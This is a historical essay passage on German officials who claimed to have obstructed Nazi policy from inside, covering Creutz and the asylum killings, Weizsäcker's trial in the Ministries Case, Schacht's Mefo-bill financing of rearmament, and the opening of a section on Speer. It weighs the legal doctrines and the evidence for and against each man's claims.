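In 1940 and 1941 a secret office in Berlin organised the gassing of about 70,000 patients from German asylums, a programme officials called "euthanasia". Asylums filled in a form for each patient, stating the diagnosis and whether the patient could do useful work. Medical assessors, who usually had not seen the patient, marked on the form whether he or she should live or die. The office then sent the asylums transport lists, and the provincial administrations, which ran many of the asylums, helped to move the patients.

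A doctor or official could try to protect a patient by exaggerating her ability to work, asking the office to strike out her name, or sending her home to her family before the transport came. But he could usually do this only for some patients, and he had to hand over others to keep the office's trust.

Walter Creutz was the medical officer in the administration of the Rhine Province from 1935 to 1945. He was tried in Düsseldorf between 1948 and 1950 for crimes against humanity, along with four other doctors. The archive record of the judgment, *Urteil des Schwurgerichtes Düsseldorf im Verfahren gegen Prof. Dr. Walter Creutz*, lists them as Felix Weißenfeld, Max Rohde, Kurt Pohlisch and Friedrich Panse. The court acquitted Creutz of complicity in murder, finding that he had done his best to sabotage the programme and had saved up to 3,000 patients.

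For decades historians of science repeated this, and the Rhineland gained a reputation as a centre of resistance to the killings. Schmuhl (2013), in *Walter Creutz und die „Euthanasie“ in der Rheinprovinz*, recounts that since the 1980s several authors have argued that Creutz collaborated and that there is little or no evidence that he resisted. Schmuhl thinks this view is as one-sided as the old one and in places grossly distorts the sources. He places Creutz somewhere between resistance and collaboration. An official who saved some patients by cooperating over others would be expected to leave evidence of both.

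The figure of 3,000 has the same problem as Lösener's 100,000. Hitler halted the gassing in August 1941, so a few months' delay could save a patient's life. But doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war, so someone kept off a transport in 1941 could still die in an asylum in 1944.

Lists also raise a problem that definitions do not. Suppose that an asylum has a hundred patients on a list and the doctor gets twenty-five struck off. If the transport leaves with seventy-five people, he has spared twenty-five. If the office sends for twenty-five others to fill the empty places, the number of deaths is the same, and he has only changed who dies:

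*Lives spared = names removed − names substituted*

A court that counts only the names removed will overstate the rescue unless it also asks whether anyone else took their places.

### Justified, excused or merely unpunished

German lawyers called the doctors' situation a collision of duties (*Pflichtenkollision*). A doctor had a duty not to help kill any patient and a duty to save those he could. If he could save some only by reporting others, he had to breach one duty or the other.

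The criminal code had no rule for this. Its provision on necessity covered only people who acted to save themselves or their relatives. In 1927 the highest German court had added a defence that was not in the code, extra-statutory necessity (*übergesetzlicher Notstand*), for doctors who ended a pregnancy to save the woman's life. The court reasoned that one may sacrifice a lesser legal interest to protect a greater one. This fits the asylum cases badly, because the lives of the patients sacrificed and those saved were of equal worth, and only the numbers differed.

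A court that did not want to punish such a doctor could explain its decision in three ways:

| How the court classifies the act | Was it lawful? | Was the doctor to blame? | Could the court still punish people who helped him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | Yes | No | No |
| Excused | No | No | Yes |
| Personally exempt from punishment | No | Yes | Yes |

The doctor goes unpunished either way, but whether reporting a patient was lawful determines whether others had a right to resist. If it was lawful, a patient who struggled or a nurse who hid her was obstructing a lawful act.

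One of the leading cases came from Münster in Westphalia. *Der Prozeß der weiteren Rehabilitierung und offenen Wiedereingliederung der Kriegsverbrecher* (1955), an article in an East German law journal, reports that in 1949 a court there tried three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about 1,000 people. The judges indignantly condemned the programme but acquitted all three on the ground of extra-statutory necessity, because the doctors had left some patients off the list. German lawyers disagreed about whether this defence made an act lawful or only excused the person who did it.

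The Supreme Court for the British Zone was stricter. It refused to weigh some lives against others, so saving many patients could not make it lawful to help kill a few. It would allow at most a personal exemption from punishment, and it wanted the facts examined again. This seems the better answer because it makes allowance for a doctor who had no blameless choice, but relatives of the people he reported are not told that he acted lawfully.

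The East German article treated all these doctrines as devices for letting war criminals go free. It was propaganda, but it identified a real weakness. A doctor who had cooperated willingly and spared a few patients because they were useful in the laundry or because he liked them could describe his conduct in the same words as one who had tried to save as many as possible. The doctrine is only as reliable as the evidence of the doctor's intentions, and much of that evidence came from the accused and their colleagues.

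The Düsseldorf judges' ruling was more flattering to Creutz than a personal exemption or a conviction like Stuckart's would have been. They found that he had sabotaged the programme, and so treated his cooperation as a cover for resistance. Later historians who challenged that finding were therefore disputing the purpose of his cooperation as well as the numbers involved.

### Who gets exempted

Lösener never had to choose between individuals. When he moved the line from one Jewish grandparent to three, he took people out of the persecuted group without putting anyone else in. That makes his method easier to defend than a doctor's choice between two patients on the same ward. It also made it easier for him to avoid thinking about the people who remained in the group, because he could treat them as a category that Hitler had already condemned.

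Both methods used the regime's own scale of human worth. Lösener could exempt people because they had German parents, German grandparents or a German husband or wife. A doctor's surest way to protect a patient was to show that the patient could work, which was one of the things the Berlin office asked about. An official who argued on these terms could get more people exempted, but he could do little for those the regime ranked lowest, such as a Jew with four Jewish grandparents and no German family, or a patient too ill to peel potatoes.

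## Signing in public, opposing in private: Ernst von Weizsäcker at the Foreign Office

The Düsseldorf court believed that Walter Creutz had cooperated with the killing of patients in order to sabotage it. Ernst von Weizsäcker made a similar claim about his part in Hitler's foreign policy. A former naval officer, he became a diplomat in 1920 and served as state secretary at the Foreign Office from April 1938 to the spring of 1943. He ranked second only to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, and oversaw every division of the ministry. After the war he conceded that he had looked like a willing or at least consenting official, but said he had secretly obstructed Hitler's policy throughout and supported plans for the army to remove Hitler.

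Weizsäcker's name comes first in the formal title of the Ministries Case. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #11* counts 21 defendants, including three ministers, and describes the trial as the longest at Nuremberg after the International Military Tribunal's. Three American judges heard the case: William Christianson (presiding), Robert Maguire and Leon Powers.

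The judges had to decide how to treat Weizsäcker's claim that his "yes" had meant "no". The *Judgment* calls this a defence "readily available to the most guilty", to be accepted "only when fully corroborated". The judges also recognised that nobody plotting against a dictator could leave obvious evidence. They therefore compared Weizsäcker's account with his actions, and gave more weight to documents from the time and to foreign witnesses than to his friends' later statements.

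Weizsäcker made a poor witness. He claimed to have forgotten important events and wanted to see the documents before he would discuss them. He also had not mentioned any resistance when he testified before the International Military Tribunal or wrote affidavits for subordinates who faced denazification. He explained that he was "not a man to boast about himself". The judges later learned that his lawyers had advised him not to answer without documents, and called that advice improper in Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants* (1949). His evasiveness looks less suspicious given this advice, but his testimony is still no more informative.

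### Warnings to London

In the summer of 1938, as Hitler prepared to attack Czechoslovakia, Ribbentrop boasted that Germany could win a war against Britain and France as well if it had to. Weizsäcker's notes record that he told Ribbentrop on 21 July that Germany would lose such a war, and that conquering a country with aeroplanes was a "Utopian dream". In a secret report at the end of August, he warned that the Western powers could defeat Germany by blockade alone.

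The notes show that he opposed this war, but not that he objected to destroying Czechoslovakia. In August he argued that Germany should wait until the British had lost interest and would tolerate an attack. The notes alone don't show whether he meant this or chose the only kind of argument that Ribbentrop would listen to, much as Lösener avoided speaking of pity.

The warnings Weizsäcker sent abroad are stronger evidence of his opposition. He sent them through two diplomats, Erich Kordt at the ministry in Berlin and his brother Theodor at the embassy in London. On 5 September 1938 Theodor told the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, that Hitler was about to attack Czechoslovakia. Through 1938 and 1939 Theodor was in close and sometimes daily contact with Sir Robert Vansittart, the British government's chief diplomatic adviser, and Erich travelled to London several times to speak to Vansittart.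 The brothers passed on news of Hitler's negotiations with Mussolini and of his plan to come to terms with the Soviet Union.

Halifax confirmed after the war that he had received the information and that Erich had taken "very great risks". He knew less about Weizsäcker and had never had official contact with him, but his advisers and the British ambassador in Berlin had often described the state secretary as a convinced opponent of the Nazis who hindered Ribbentrop where he could. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, who had links to the German opposition, gave similar evidence. Bell added that after the war began Weizsäcker had encouraged a Norwegian bishop's attempt to start peace talks.

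Vansittart took the opposite view and called Weizsäcker the chief executant of Ribbentrop's policy, although he had received many of the warnings himself. The judges preferred the evidence of Halifax and Bell, whom the prosecution had not asked to cross-examine, and had no doubt that the Kordts were acting for Weizsäcker. They also had the diary of Ulrich von Hassell, a diplomat whom the regime executed after the July plot. On 16 September 1938 Hassell wrote that Weizsäcker had complained that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had apparently not made it clear enough that Britain would fight. The court acquitted Weizsäcker over the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region that Britain and France let Hitler annex under the Munich Agreement two weeks after Hassell's entry.

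Weizsäcker gave similar warnings before the invasion of Poland. In mid-August 1939 he told the British ambassador that the Soviet Union would give the Poles almost no help and would eventually share in the spoils. Hitler and Stalin signed their pact about a week later. According to Weizsäcker's own memoranda, he offered Ribbentrop his resignation on 31 August, the day before the attack. The judges found these memoranda "suspiciously 'pat'", as if he had written them for posterity, but Hassell's diary supported much of their content. The court also cleared him over Poland.

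### The winter after Munich

Weizsäcker behaved differently between these two crises. At Munich the four powers had raised the prospect of guaranteeing what remained of Czechoslovakia, and he had to deal with foreign diplomats who asked about it. In December 1938 he asked the French ambassador, with a smile, whether the matter could not be forgotten. In February 1939 he prepared a reply to the British arguing that a Western guarantee would only make disputes in the region worse.

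German troops marched into the Czech lands in mid-March 1939. When the French ambassador protested, Weizsäcker told him to "abstain from giving us any lessons". Three days later he refused to accept a written protest and said that the Czech president had come to Berlin at his own wish, though Hitler had bullied the president into giving up his country. Weizsäcker admitted at his trial that he had known his statements were false.

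Weizsäcker could point to three things he had done to prevent the invasion. He had asked the German legation in Prague for a report showing how cooperative the Czechs were. He had sent a colleague to Switzerland to suggest, through a banker, that Britain send a leading figure to impress Hitler. He had also made what he considered a significant gesture to the Italian ambassador. The judges called these steps "anemic" and doubted that the report from Prague could have helped, since it described a weak country with no friends.

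The judges thought that before Munich Weizsäcker had feared a war Germany would lose, and that afterwards he saw nobody would fight for the Czechs. If they were right, his opposition depended on how much danger Germany was in, which greatly weakens his claim to have opposed aggression as such. They wrote that "silent disapproval is not a defense to action" and convicted him for his part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

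In December 1949 Maguire and Powers set the conviction aside. They held that Weizsäcker had not deceived anyone before the invasion, since the Czech diplomats knew their danger and his replies had made it plain to Paris and London that Germany was abandoning the guarantee. His worst lies came after the troops had moved, too late to help the invasion. Christianson dissented, saying that reviewing the evidence again had strengthened his belief in Weizsäcker's guilt. The majority probably had the better legal argument, but even they described his warnings that winter as half-hearted.

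### Six thousand people from France

The conviction that was not overturned rested largely on a short exchange of letters. On 9 March 1942 Adolf Eichmann wrote to the Foreign Office that the SS intended to deport to Auschwitz 1,000 French and stateless Jews under arrest in France, and asked whether the ministry objected. Two days later the SS asked to add another 5,000. Martin Luther, the under secretary whose department dealt with the SS on Jewish matters, consulted the embassy in Paris, which had no objection.

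Ernst Woermann, the head of the Political Department, approved the draft reply, which stated that the Foreign Office had "no misgivings". Weizsäcker changed this to "no objections" and initialed the paper. One of Luther's subordinates sent the answer to the SS on 20 March.

What Weizsäcker meant by the change is unclear. A person can have misgivings and still raise no objection, so he may have been removing an untrue statement about his feelings while still letting the deportation proceed. The judges thought the two phrases meant almost the same thing for their purposes. A ministry veteran whom Woermann had called as a witness testified, somewhat reluctantly, that an official who initialled a draft outwardly approved it, whatever his private reservations.

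Weizsäcker also added a few words by hand, and the two sides disagreed about how to translate them. The court first read them as "to be selected by the police". The defence said they referred to Jews described in police records. The judges later assumed that the defence was right but found that it made no difference, because nobody claimed that these people were criminals, and the law would not have allowed Germany to deport them to slave labour or death even if they had been.

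At his trial Weizsäcker said that the Germans were shooting hostages in France at the time, so Jews interned there might have been safer in the East. He added that the name Auschwitz had meant nothing to anyone in those days. He presented this as what he had probably thought and did not claim to remember thinking it.

The judges did not believe that Weizsäcker had expected the deported people to be safe. SS killing squads in Poland and the occupied Soviet Union sent regular reports to the Foreign Office, and he had initialled many of them. In October 1941 a subordinate passed on a complaint from Sweden, which looked after Dutch interests in Germany. The Germans had taken about 600 Dutch Jews to Mauthausen. More than 400 of them, mostly young men, were already dead, and the deaths seemed to cluster on particular days. Weizsäcker's son testified that he and his father had known during the war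 that the regime was killing Jews, though not where or how.

Weizsäcker's lawyers argued that the judges had wrongly assumed he knew about the extermination programme at Auschwitz. The judges replied that they had not assumed this, and that it was enough that he knew deportation would end in death, whether by murder, hunger or exhaustion.

### "No" and "no objection"

Weizsäcker maintained that the Foreign Office had not started the deportations and could not have stopped them. The judges answered that the SS had nevertheless asked for its opinion. In its ruling of December 1949, Military Tribunal IV explained that only the Foreign Office had authority within the government to advise on international law. The deportation clearly violated that law, and neither Weizsäcker nor Woermann claimed otherwise. If they had told the SS that the deportation was illegal and the SS had gone ahead anyway,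 they would have done their duty and the court would have cleared them.

That is why the judges saw "a vast difference between saying 'no' and saying 'no objection'". They thought it "idle to speculate" about whether the SS would have listened to a refusal, because the two men were guilty of consenting either way. The same approach had helped Weizsäcker over the warnings to London, which did not prevent the war. He was acquitted on Poland and the Sudetenland without having to show that the warnings had changed anything.

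Under this rule, an accomplice in a criminal court cannot excuse himself with the replacement argument that the killer would have found someone else. But a historian who wants to know whether Weizsäcker's service prevented anything worse still has to estimate what would have happened if he had refused.

Powers disagreed with the other two judges about the letter to the SS. He thought the Foreign Office could object only on grounds of foreign policy and had none here, so its so-called consent merely recognised that it had no right to object. The other judges replied that the leaders of a ministry responsible for international law could not simply ask whether Germany would get away with a crime. Powers's description does fit the way the ministry often worked, but his view would make the ministry less responsible for victims who had less support abroad.

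Weizsäcker said he stayed in office to hold the opposition together, by passing information between its groups and keeping its members in useful jobs, and because he hoped to help negotiate a peace. "We believe him," the judges wrote, but they would consider these motives only as grounds for a lighter sentence. They held that an official cannot consent to murder because he "hopes eventually to be able to rid society of the chief murderer", since the killing was about to happen and the overthrow of Hitler was "but a future hope".

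The judges had stated a general principle earlier in the *Judgment* that good intentions do not excuse someone who commits serious crimes in the hope of preventing others, and that kindness to individuals does not excuse crimes against "the unknown many". One of Weizsäcker's own witnesses, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, accepted much of this. Schlabrendorff, who had taken part in the July plot, testified that belonging to the resistance did not justify joining in the murder of Jews.

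### When he did object

Other papers from the trial suggest that Weizsäcker could sometimes object without losing his job. This weakens one possible defense of him. A defender could argue that the court was too strict, because a secret opponent who objects to everything will soon lose the post that makes him useful. That argument would be serious if Weizsäcker had needed to approve the deportation to keep his cover.

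In November 1941 Weizsäcker advised against holding American Jews whom the German army had arrested in France, because the United States might retaliate against Germans. Ribbentrop agreed that the army should release those who were not facing criminal charges. In the summer of 1942 the ministry's representative in The Hague proposed stripping all Dutch Jews of their nationality, so that Sweden could no longer ask what had happened to them. Weizsäcker referred the plan to the ministry's lawyers, who advised that it would not keep Sweden from intervening and that harsh treatment of Dutch Jews might rebound on Germans in the Dutch colonies. He then wrote that the reasons given for the decree were insufficient, and it was never issued. The judges thought he had probably meant to obstruct the deportations, and they did not hold him liable.

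Weizsäcker raised the Dutch objection only a few months after the letter about the Jews in France, and he remained state secretary until the following spring. The third premise of his defence, that the post gave him room to reduce harm, is therefore at least partly true. That room also makes his silence in March 1942 harder to excuse.

But his achievements were limited. The lawyers whose advice stopped the Dutch decree also recommended that the police keep secret where deported Jews were and whether they had died. Weizsäcker did not explain why he left this advice in place. The first trains, carrying 1,080 people each, had already left the Netherlands. When he spoke up for American Jews in 1941, he told the embassy in Paris that there was no objection to arresting Jews of European nationality.

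Weizsäcker was most effective when a foreign government might retaliate, and the stateless Jews on Eichmann's list had no government to do so. Lösener's exemptions had a similar limit, because they depended on German relatives. The judges thought Weizsäcker could still have made a practical argument by telling Ribbentrop that the deportation would turn the French against Germany and cause horror around the world. They found no evidence that he had tried.

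Some of Weizsäcker's other work in 1942 went directly against exempting people from deportation. In a long report on the deportations that August, Luther told Ribbentrop that Weizsäcker and Woermann had instructed the German legation in Slovakia to ask for 20,000 young, strong Jews. The two men had later signed an instruction to tell the Slovak president that his exclusion of 35,000 Jews from deportation had surprised Germany.

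Weizsäcker denied ever seeing this report. The prosecution produced a copy with marks in brown pencil, the colour Ribbentrop had assigned to him. He replied that other people used brown pencils too. The judges concluded that he had seen the report and that it was substantially accurate, partly because Luther would have been reckless to invent his superiors' approval in a report to Ribbentrop. If the judges were right, Weizsäcker had helped press a foreign government to give up the kind of exemption that Lösener was proud of winning.

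His son also told the court that Weizsäcker had not protested openly because he thought a protest would make him a martyr without helping the Jews. That may be true of a public protest, but Eichmann had asked for an answer in an official letter, and a legal objection would have been a routine reply. Weizsäcker also did not have to remain state secretary. The judges found that none of the defendants had acted under duress, because superiors would not have kept officials who constantly objected. Weizsäcker eventually asked for another post and became ambassador to the Vatican in 1943.

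### Seven years, then five

On 14 April 1949 the court sentenced Weizsäcker to seven years in prison, counted from his arrest in July 1947. Time magazine reported that when guards led him in, an American colonel's wife whispered, "Why, look at that nice old man."

Weizsäcker had more powerful sympathisers too. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the House of Commons that the prosecution was a "deadly error". The journalist Marion Dönhoff attacked the trial in the weekly *Die Zeit*, and the Kordt brothers campaigned for their former chief. His defence team included Hellmut Becker, the son of a former Prussian minister of culture, and Weizsäcker's son Richard, a law student who later became president of West Germany. Other diplomats and members of the old conservative elite stood to gain from an acquittal, because people who believed that Weizsäcker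 had served the regime in order to resist it might believe the same of them. In 2010 a commission of historians rejected this picture of the ministry.

On 12 December 1949 the judges set aside Weizsäcker's conviction for aggression and cut his sentence to five years. They upheld his conviction over the deportations, so the campaigners did not get the acquittal they wanted. Maguire was the only judge in the majority on both questions. He joined Powers in clearing Weizsäcker over Czechoslovakia and Christianson in upholding the conviction for the letter to the SS.

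Weizsäcker left prison in October 1950 after three years and three months, once the American High Commissioner's legal staff had re-examined his case. He published a memoir, written in his cell, in which he again presented himself as a supporter of the resistance. He died in August 1951.

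## Serving first and objecting later: Hjalmar Schacht and German rearmament

Hjalmar Schacht served Hitler's policy first and objected to it later, whereas Weizsäcker said that he had served and obstructed it during the same years. Schacht became president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, in March 1933 and economics minister in August 1934, and he found much of the money and raw materials for the first years of rearmament. From about 1936 he complained that the government was spending too much on arms, and in January 1939 Hitler dismissed him from the bank. After the war he said he had tried to slow rearmament.

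Schacht had also run the Reichsbank from 1923 to 1930, when he used its independence to force decisions on elected governments. He was far more obliging to Hitler. When Hitler asked what the bank could contribute to creating jobs and rearming, Schacht replied, "Any amount, my Führer." *In Search of the Reichsbank*, a history of the bank, cites the view that he considered independence necessary in a democracy full of politicians demanding money, but less so under a dictator who would listen to sound advice. He expected to give that advice himself, and Wilhelm Vocke, another of the bank's directors, remembered him saying of Hitler, "I will steer him!"

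Schacht had also helped put Hitler in power. In November 1932 he collected industrialists' signatures calling for Hitler's appointment as chancellor, and in February 1933 he asked industrialists for three million marks for the Nazi election campaign. Iona Nikitchenko, the Soviet judge at Nuremberg, listed both actions in a dissenting opinion printed in the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of German Major War Criminals*. Schacht could not claim, as a career official like Schlegelberger could, that he was already in office when the dictatorship began.

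### How a Mefo bill worked

Hitler's government could not openly borrow what it needed. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to rearm, the law allowed the Reichsbank to lend the government only 100 million Reichsmarks, and a large visible deficit would have alerted foreign governments.

Schacht got round this with a company that made and sold nothing, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo. A consortium of steel industrialists provided its capital of one million Reichsmarks, according to a review in La Vie des idées (2013) of Adam Tooze's economic history of Nazi Germany. The defence ministry and the Reichsbank each appointed one of its two directors.

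The Nuremberg prosecutors' description of the scheme, quoted by Pilkington (2013), in *Hjalmar Schacht, Mefo Bills and the Restoration of the German Economy 1933-1939*, begins with the arms manufacturers:

1. A manufacturer delivered, say, a million Reichsmarks' worth of guns to the state. It then drew a bill on Mefo, which means that it wrote out a demand for payment on a fixed date.
2. Mefo accepted the bill by signing it, and so took on the debt. The state guaranteed payment, since Mefo could never have paid.
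3. The manufacturer could keep the bill and earn 4 percent interest, use it to pay a supplier, or sell it to any German bank for slightly less than its face value.
4. The bank could sell the bill on to the Reichsbank, which could create the money to pay for it.
5. The bill fell due after six months, but the government could extend it by three months at a time, for up to five years.

On paper, one private company owed money to another. The law allowed the Reichsbank to buy commercial bills, so it could lend far beyond the legal limit without appearing to lend to the government. Neither the debt nor the weapons had to appear in the budget. Many holders kept their bills for the interest because they were confident they could cash them later, and this delayed the effect on prices.

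The government had already financed public works with similar bills in 1932, so another banker could probably have copied the method if he had been willing. Schacht's predecessor, Hans Luther, had twice refused credit for job-creation schemes, though he became more cooperative after Germany stopped paying reparations for the First World War.

By 1938 the government had 19 billion Reichsmarks in ordinary bonds and had issued about 12 billion in Mefo bills, which was 120 times what the Reichsbank could lawfully lend it directly. Schacht testified, in a transcript published by Harvard Law School, that the bank's credit had paid for about a third of rearmament up to the spring of 1938, which implies total arms spending of some 36 billion. The historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, estimates that the bills came to about 10 billion and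 provided around half of the funding. That share can only be true of the early years, because he also puts the cost of the whole peacetime programme at more than 60 billion. The bills mattered most at the beginning, when the government had few other ways to pay.

### Raw materials and plans for war

Germany could not use Mefo bills to pay foreign suppliers, and it was short of foreign currency. In September 1934 Schacht introduced the New Plan, under which the state decided which imports to allow. He made agreements with countries in South America and south-eastern Europe that supplied raw materials and took payment in Reichsmarks, which they could generally spend only on German goods. This let Germany keep importing what its arms factories needed without using up its reserves of gold and dollars. In a speech in November 1938, Schacht said that this system had played a tremendous part in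 rearmament.

A secret law of May 1935 also made Schacht plenipotentiary for the war economy and charged him with putting all economic resources "in the service of warfare". His staff planned how to distribute raw materials and labour in wartime and prepared 80 million ration cards. In January 1937 he wrote that he had designed these arrangements so that the economy would need no reorganisation if war came.

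### The quarrel over spending

Schacht and Hitler had few disagreements while millions of Germans were unemployed, because arms orders created jobs. By 1936 the country had reached full employment, and more arms spending pushed prices up. Schacht and Carl Goerdeler, then the price commissioner, urged Hitler to spend less on the military and trade more with other countries. Hitler instead put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four Year Plan to make Germany self-sufficient in the raw materials it would need for war.

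Göring gradually took over Schacht's powers, and Schacht left the Economics Ministry in November 1937. It is less clear how far they disagreed about policy. Nikitchenko quoted a letter that Schacht wrote to Göring three weeks before he left, saying he did not think their opinions on economic policy could differ. Schacht testified that they had differed in "matters of procedure". He may have written the letter only to be polite to a dangerous rival, but it is poor evidence that he took a stand against war.

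Hitler kept Schacht in the cabinet as minister without portfolio because his resignation would have looked bad abroad. Schacht held the title and drew the salary until January 1943, so the regime continued to use his reputation, though it had long since stopped taking his advice.

Schacht was still president of the Reichsbank. He demanded that the government stop issuing Mefo bills and repay the old ones, and threatened to resign if it refused. The government stopped issuing new bills in the spring of 1938 and repaid a small amount of the old ones. It borrowed on the capital market instead, until it could raise no more there. On 2 January 1939 Hitler asked Schacht for Reichsbank credit to cover the shortfall.

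### The memorandum of January 1939

Five days later all the bank's directors signed a memorandum to Hitler, although normally only the president and vice-president would have signed. They wrote that "reckless" public spending was threatening the currency, and that no financial technique could save it if the spending continued. The historian Christopher Kopper calls their words brave. Hitler read the memorandum on 19 January and was furious. The next day he dismissed Schacht and two other directors. Vocke and a younger colleague, Karl Blessing, had to press for weeks before Hitler let them resign.

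The directors made only financial arguments. They may have chosen the only kind that Hitler would consider, as Lösener said he had. Schacht testified that he had wanted to force his own dismissal, because the Munich crisis of September 1938 had convinced him that Hitler would go to war. Another director, Ernst Hülse, said the same, and the earliest surviving draft does date from 3 October 1938, days after the Munich Agreement.

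But other evidence makes this account harder to accept. On 29 November, with the memorandum already in preparation, Schacht gave the speech in which he praised the New Plan and boasted that the bank's credit policy had helped create an "unsurpassed" war machine, which had made the aims of German policy possible. Emil Puhl, who became the bank's vice-president, thought Schacht left to escape the dangerous consequences of his own financial operations. The bills were a debt that somebody would eventually have to repay. Fear of war and fear of bankruptcy could both have moved him, and the memorandum is consistent with either motive.

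Schacht showed much less concern for the people the government was robbing than for the currency. He attacked Julius Streicher's antisemitic agitation in a speech in August 1935 and publicly condemned the pogrom of November 1938, so he evidently had some room to object. Yet he signed decrees that stripped Jews of their property. He testified that this had troubled his conscience only "to a certain extent", and not enough to make him break with the regime. Three days after the pogrom, Blessing represented the Reichsbank at a conference that agreed to fine German Jews one billion Reichsmarks.

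### After the bank

Schacht had contacts with Hitler's opponents, and in 1938 he was involved in plans for a coup if Hitler attacked Czechoslovakia. He also continued to offer the government advice, writing in October 1941 to Walther Funk, his successor at the ministry and the bank, to suggest how Germany could exploit occupied territory more effectively. He finally lost his cabinet title in January 1943, after writing to Göring to criticise the conscription of 15-year-olds for air defence and express doubts about the war's outcome.

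The Gestapo arrested Schacht on 23 July 1944, three days after the attempt on Hitler's life, and held him in concentration camps until the end of the war. The arrest shows that the police suspected him, but not that he had done much. He seems to have taken no active part in the resistance after 1941.

### The acquittal and the dissent

The International Military Tribunal tried Schacht for conspiracy and for crimes against peace, which meant planning or waging aggressive war. The prosecutors did not charge him with war crimes or crimes against humanity, so the judges could not convict him simply for signing anti-Jewish decrees.

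The judges who tried Schacht found that he had been "a central figure in Germany's rearmament program" and that his early work explained how quickly the country became a military power again. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried the directors of the chemical company IG Farben later quoted this finding. But Schacht's judges held that their tribunal's charter did not make rearming a crime in itself. To convict him, they had to find that he had armed Germany as part of a plan for aggressive war, and therefore that he had known of such a plan. They did not think the prosecution had proved this, and they acquitted him on 1 October 1946.

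This reasoning was useful to others who had supplied the German army. When the directors of the arms manufacturer Krupp were tried by another Nuernberg Military Tribunal, their lawyers cited the acquittal. According to the text reproduced by Mazal Library, they argued that knowing war was possible or even probable was not enough, and that conviction required proof that each man had "special, positive knowledge of certain aggressive plans". That standard would make it harder to convict an expert who avoided asking what his work was for.

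Nikitchenko thought the majority had ignored the obvious. He argued that nobody was threatening Germany, and that a man who knew how much the government was spending on bombers and heavy tanks must have known what they were for. He also cited the American ambassador, William Dodd, who reported Schacht saying in September 1934 that he wanted Germany to annex territory, without war if possible, but by war if the United States stayed out. That remark is stronger evidence than the size of the arms budget because it concerns purpose. But it expresses a general ambition, and the majority required knowledge of a plan. Hitler explained his plans to a small group of ministers and commanders on 5 November 1937. Schacht, who was then on his way out of the ministry, did not attend.

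Nikitchenko was not alone in objecting to Schacht's acquittal. The chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, also said he regretted it, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *RUSSIAN JUDGE DISSENTS* (1946). Nikitchenko's dissent alone could be seen as Soviet politics, since he had said before the trial that an impartial judge would only cause delay, and he wrongly claimed that Schacht first contacted the opposition in 1943.

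German authorities then examined Schacht under the denazification laws, which did not require proof of a plan for war. One tribunal sentenced him to eight years' hard labour, but he won his appeal and went free in 1948. In 1950 a denazification court at Lüneburg cleared him again. TIME's *GERMANY* joked about his "perfect batting average", leaving out the eight-year sentence. He had offered much the same defence as before, that he had opposed Hitler's rearmament since 1934 and sympathised with the resistance.

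### Did he slow anything down?

None of these acquittals established that Schacht had restrained the regime, and his claim to have opposed rearmament since 1934 is false. In a memorandum to Hitler of May 1935, he wrote that everything else must be subordinate to rapid rearmament on a mass scale. Tooze's research also undermines the milder claim that a job-creation programme later grew out of control. According to *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, Tooze finds that the regime put military spending first from the outset. This spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 10 percent in 1935 and 20 percent in 1938, and half of that increase came before Schacht began to object.

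Schacht's best claim to have restrained the regime is that he cut off Reichsbank credit in 1938. He proudly told the tribunal that the government spent 11 billion Reichsmarks on arms in the following budget year and that "not a penny" came from the Reichsbank. He meant this as proof of his innocence, but it also shows how little the government depended on him by then, since in a single year it found almost as much money elsewhere as the Mefo bills had provided altogether.

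The refusal had some effect, because by January 1939 the government had run out of other lenders and had to come back to the bank. If Schacht had been able to keep refusing, he might have slowed rearmament. But Hitler could remove him, and replaced him with Funk. A law of June 1939 then let Hitler instruct the bank's directors and dismiss them at will. The government kept the weapons Schacht had financed and the factories that Albert Speer would later run as armaments minister.

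Schacht might have done more to restrain Hitler by refusing to serve in 1933, when the regime had a small army, empty accounts and a great need for a banker whom foreigners trusted. Hitler would probably have found someone else, perhaps someone who copied the public-works bills of 1932. But the argument that a worse man would have taken the job works differently for a technical expert than for a judge. Schlegelberger could say that his successor would be crueller, and he was right. In Schacht's job, the more dangerous successor would have been a more capable financier, and there were few of those. A less skilled one might have frightened foreign creditors or set off inflation sooner, which would have slowed rearmament.

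## The claim to be only a technician: Albert Speer

For most of the war, Albert Speer ran the German arms factories that Schacht had earlier helped to finance. Speer was an architect who became one of Hitler's favourites in the 1930s and in 1937 took charge of rebuilding Berlin. When the armaments minister, Fritz Todt, died in a plane crash in February 1942, Hitler gave Speer the post. By August 1944 Speer controlled production for the army, the navy and the air force.

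At Nuremberg, Speer said that he had concentrated on his technical work and left politics to others. According to Trommer's *Rechtfertigung und Entlastung*, a study of Speer's reputation in West Germany, he was the only defendant to accept an "overall responsibility" for what the government had done, though he did not speak of guilt. He denied until his death in 1981 that he had known about the murder of the Jews. Trommer finds it paradoxical to take responsibility for something one claims not to have known about. But this position let Speer sound more honest than the other defendants without admitting to any particular crime.

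In his final statement to the court, on 31 August 1946, Speer warned of the danger of dictatorship in an age of advanced technology. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Speers Final Statement* describes this as a speech without a word in his own defence. That description is generous, because blaming technology for Hitler's power also made Speer, the minister who had supplied the technology, look like just another part of the system.

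The technician's defence separates means from ends, so it can only help an expert whose means are innocent and who does not know what others use his work for. Speer could not easily claim that his means were innocent, because his factories depended on forced labour.

### The workers

Fritz Sauckel, a regional Party leader, was responsible for bringing foreign workers to Germany. Speer testified that he had nothing to do with recruitment. According to the summary in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Speer I*, his ministry passed on industry's requests for labour without specifying whether Germans, foreigners or prisoners of war should fill them.

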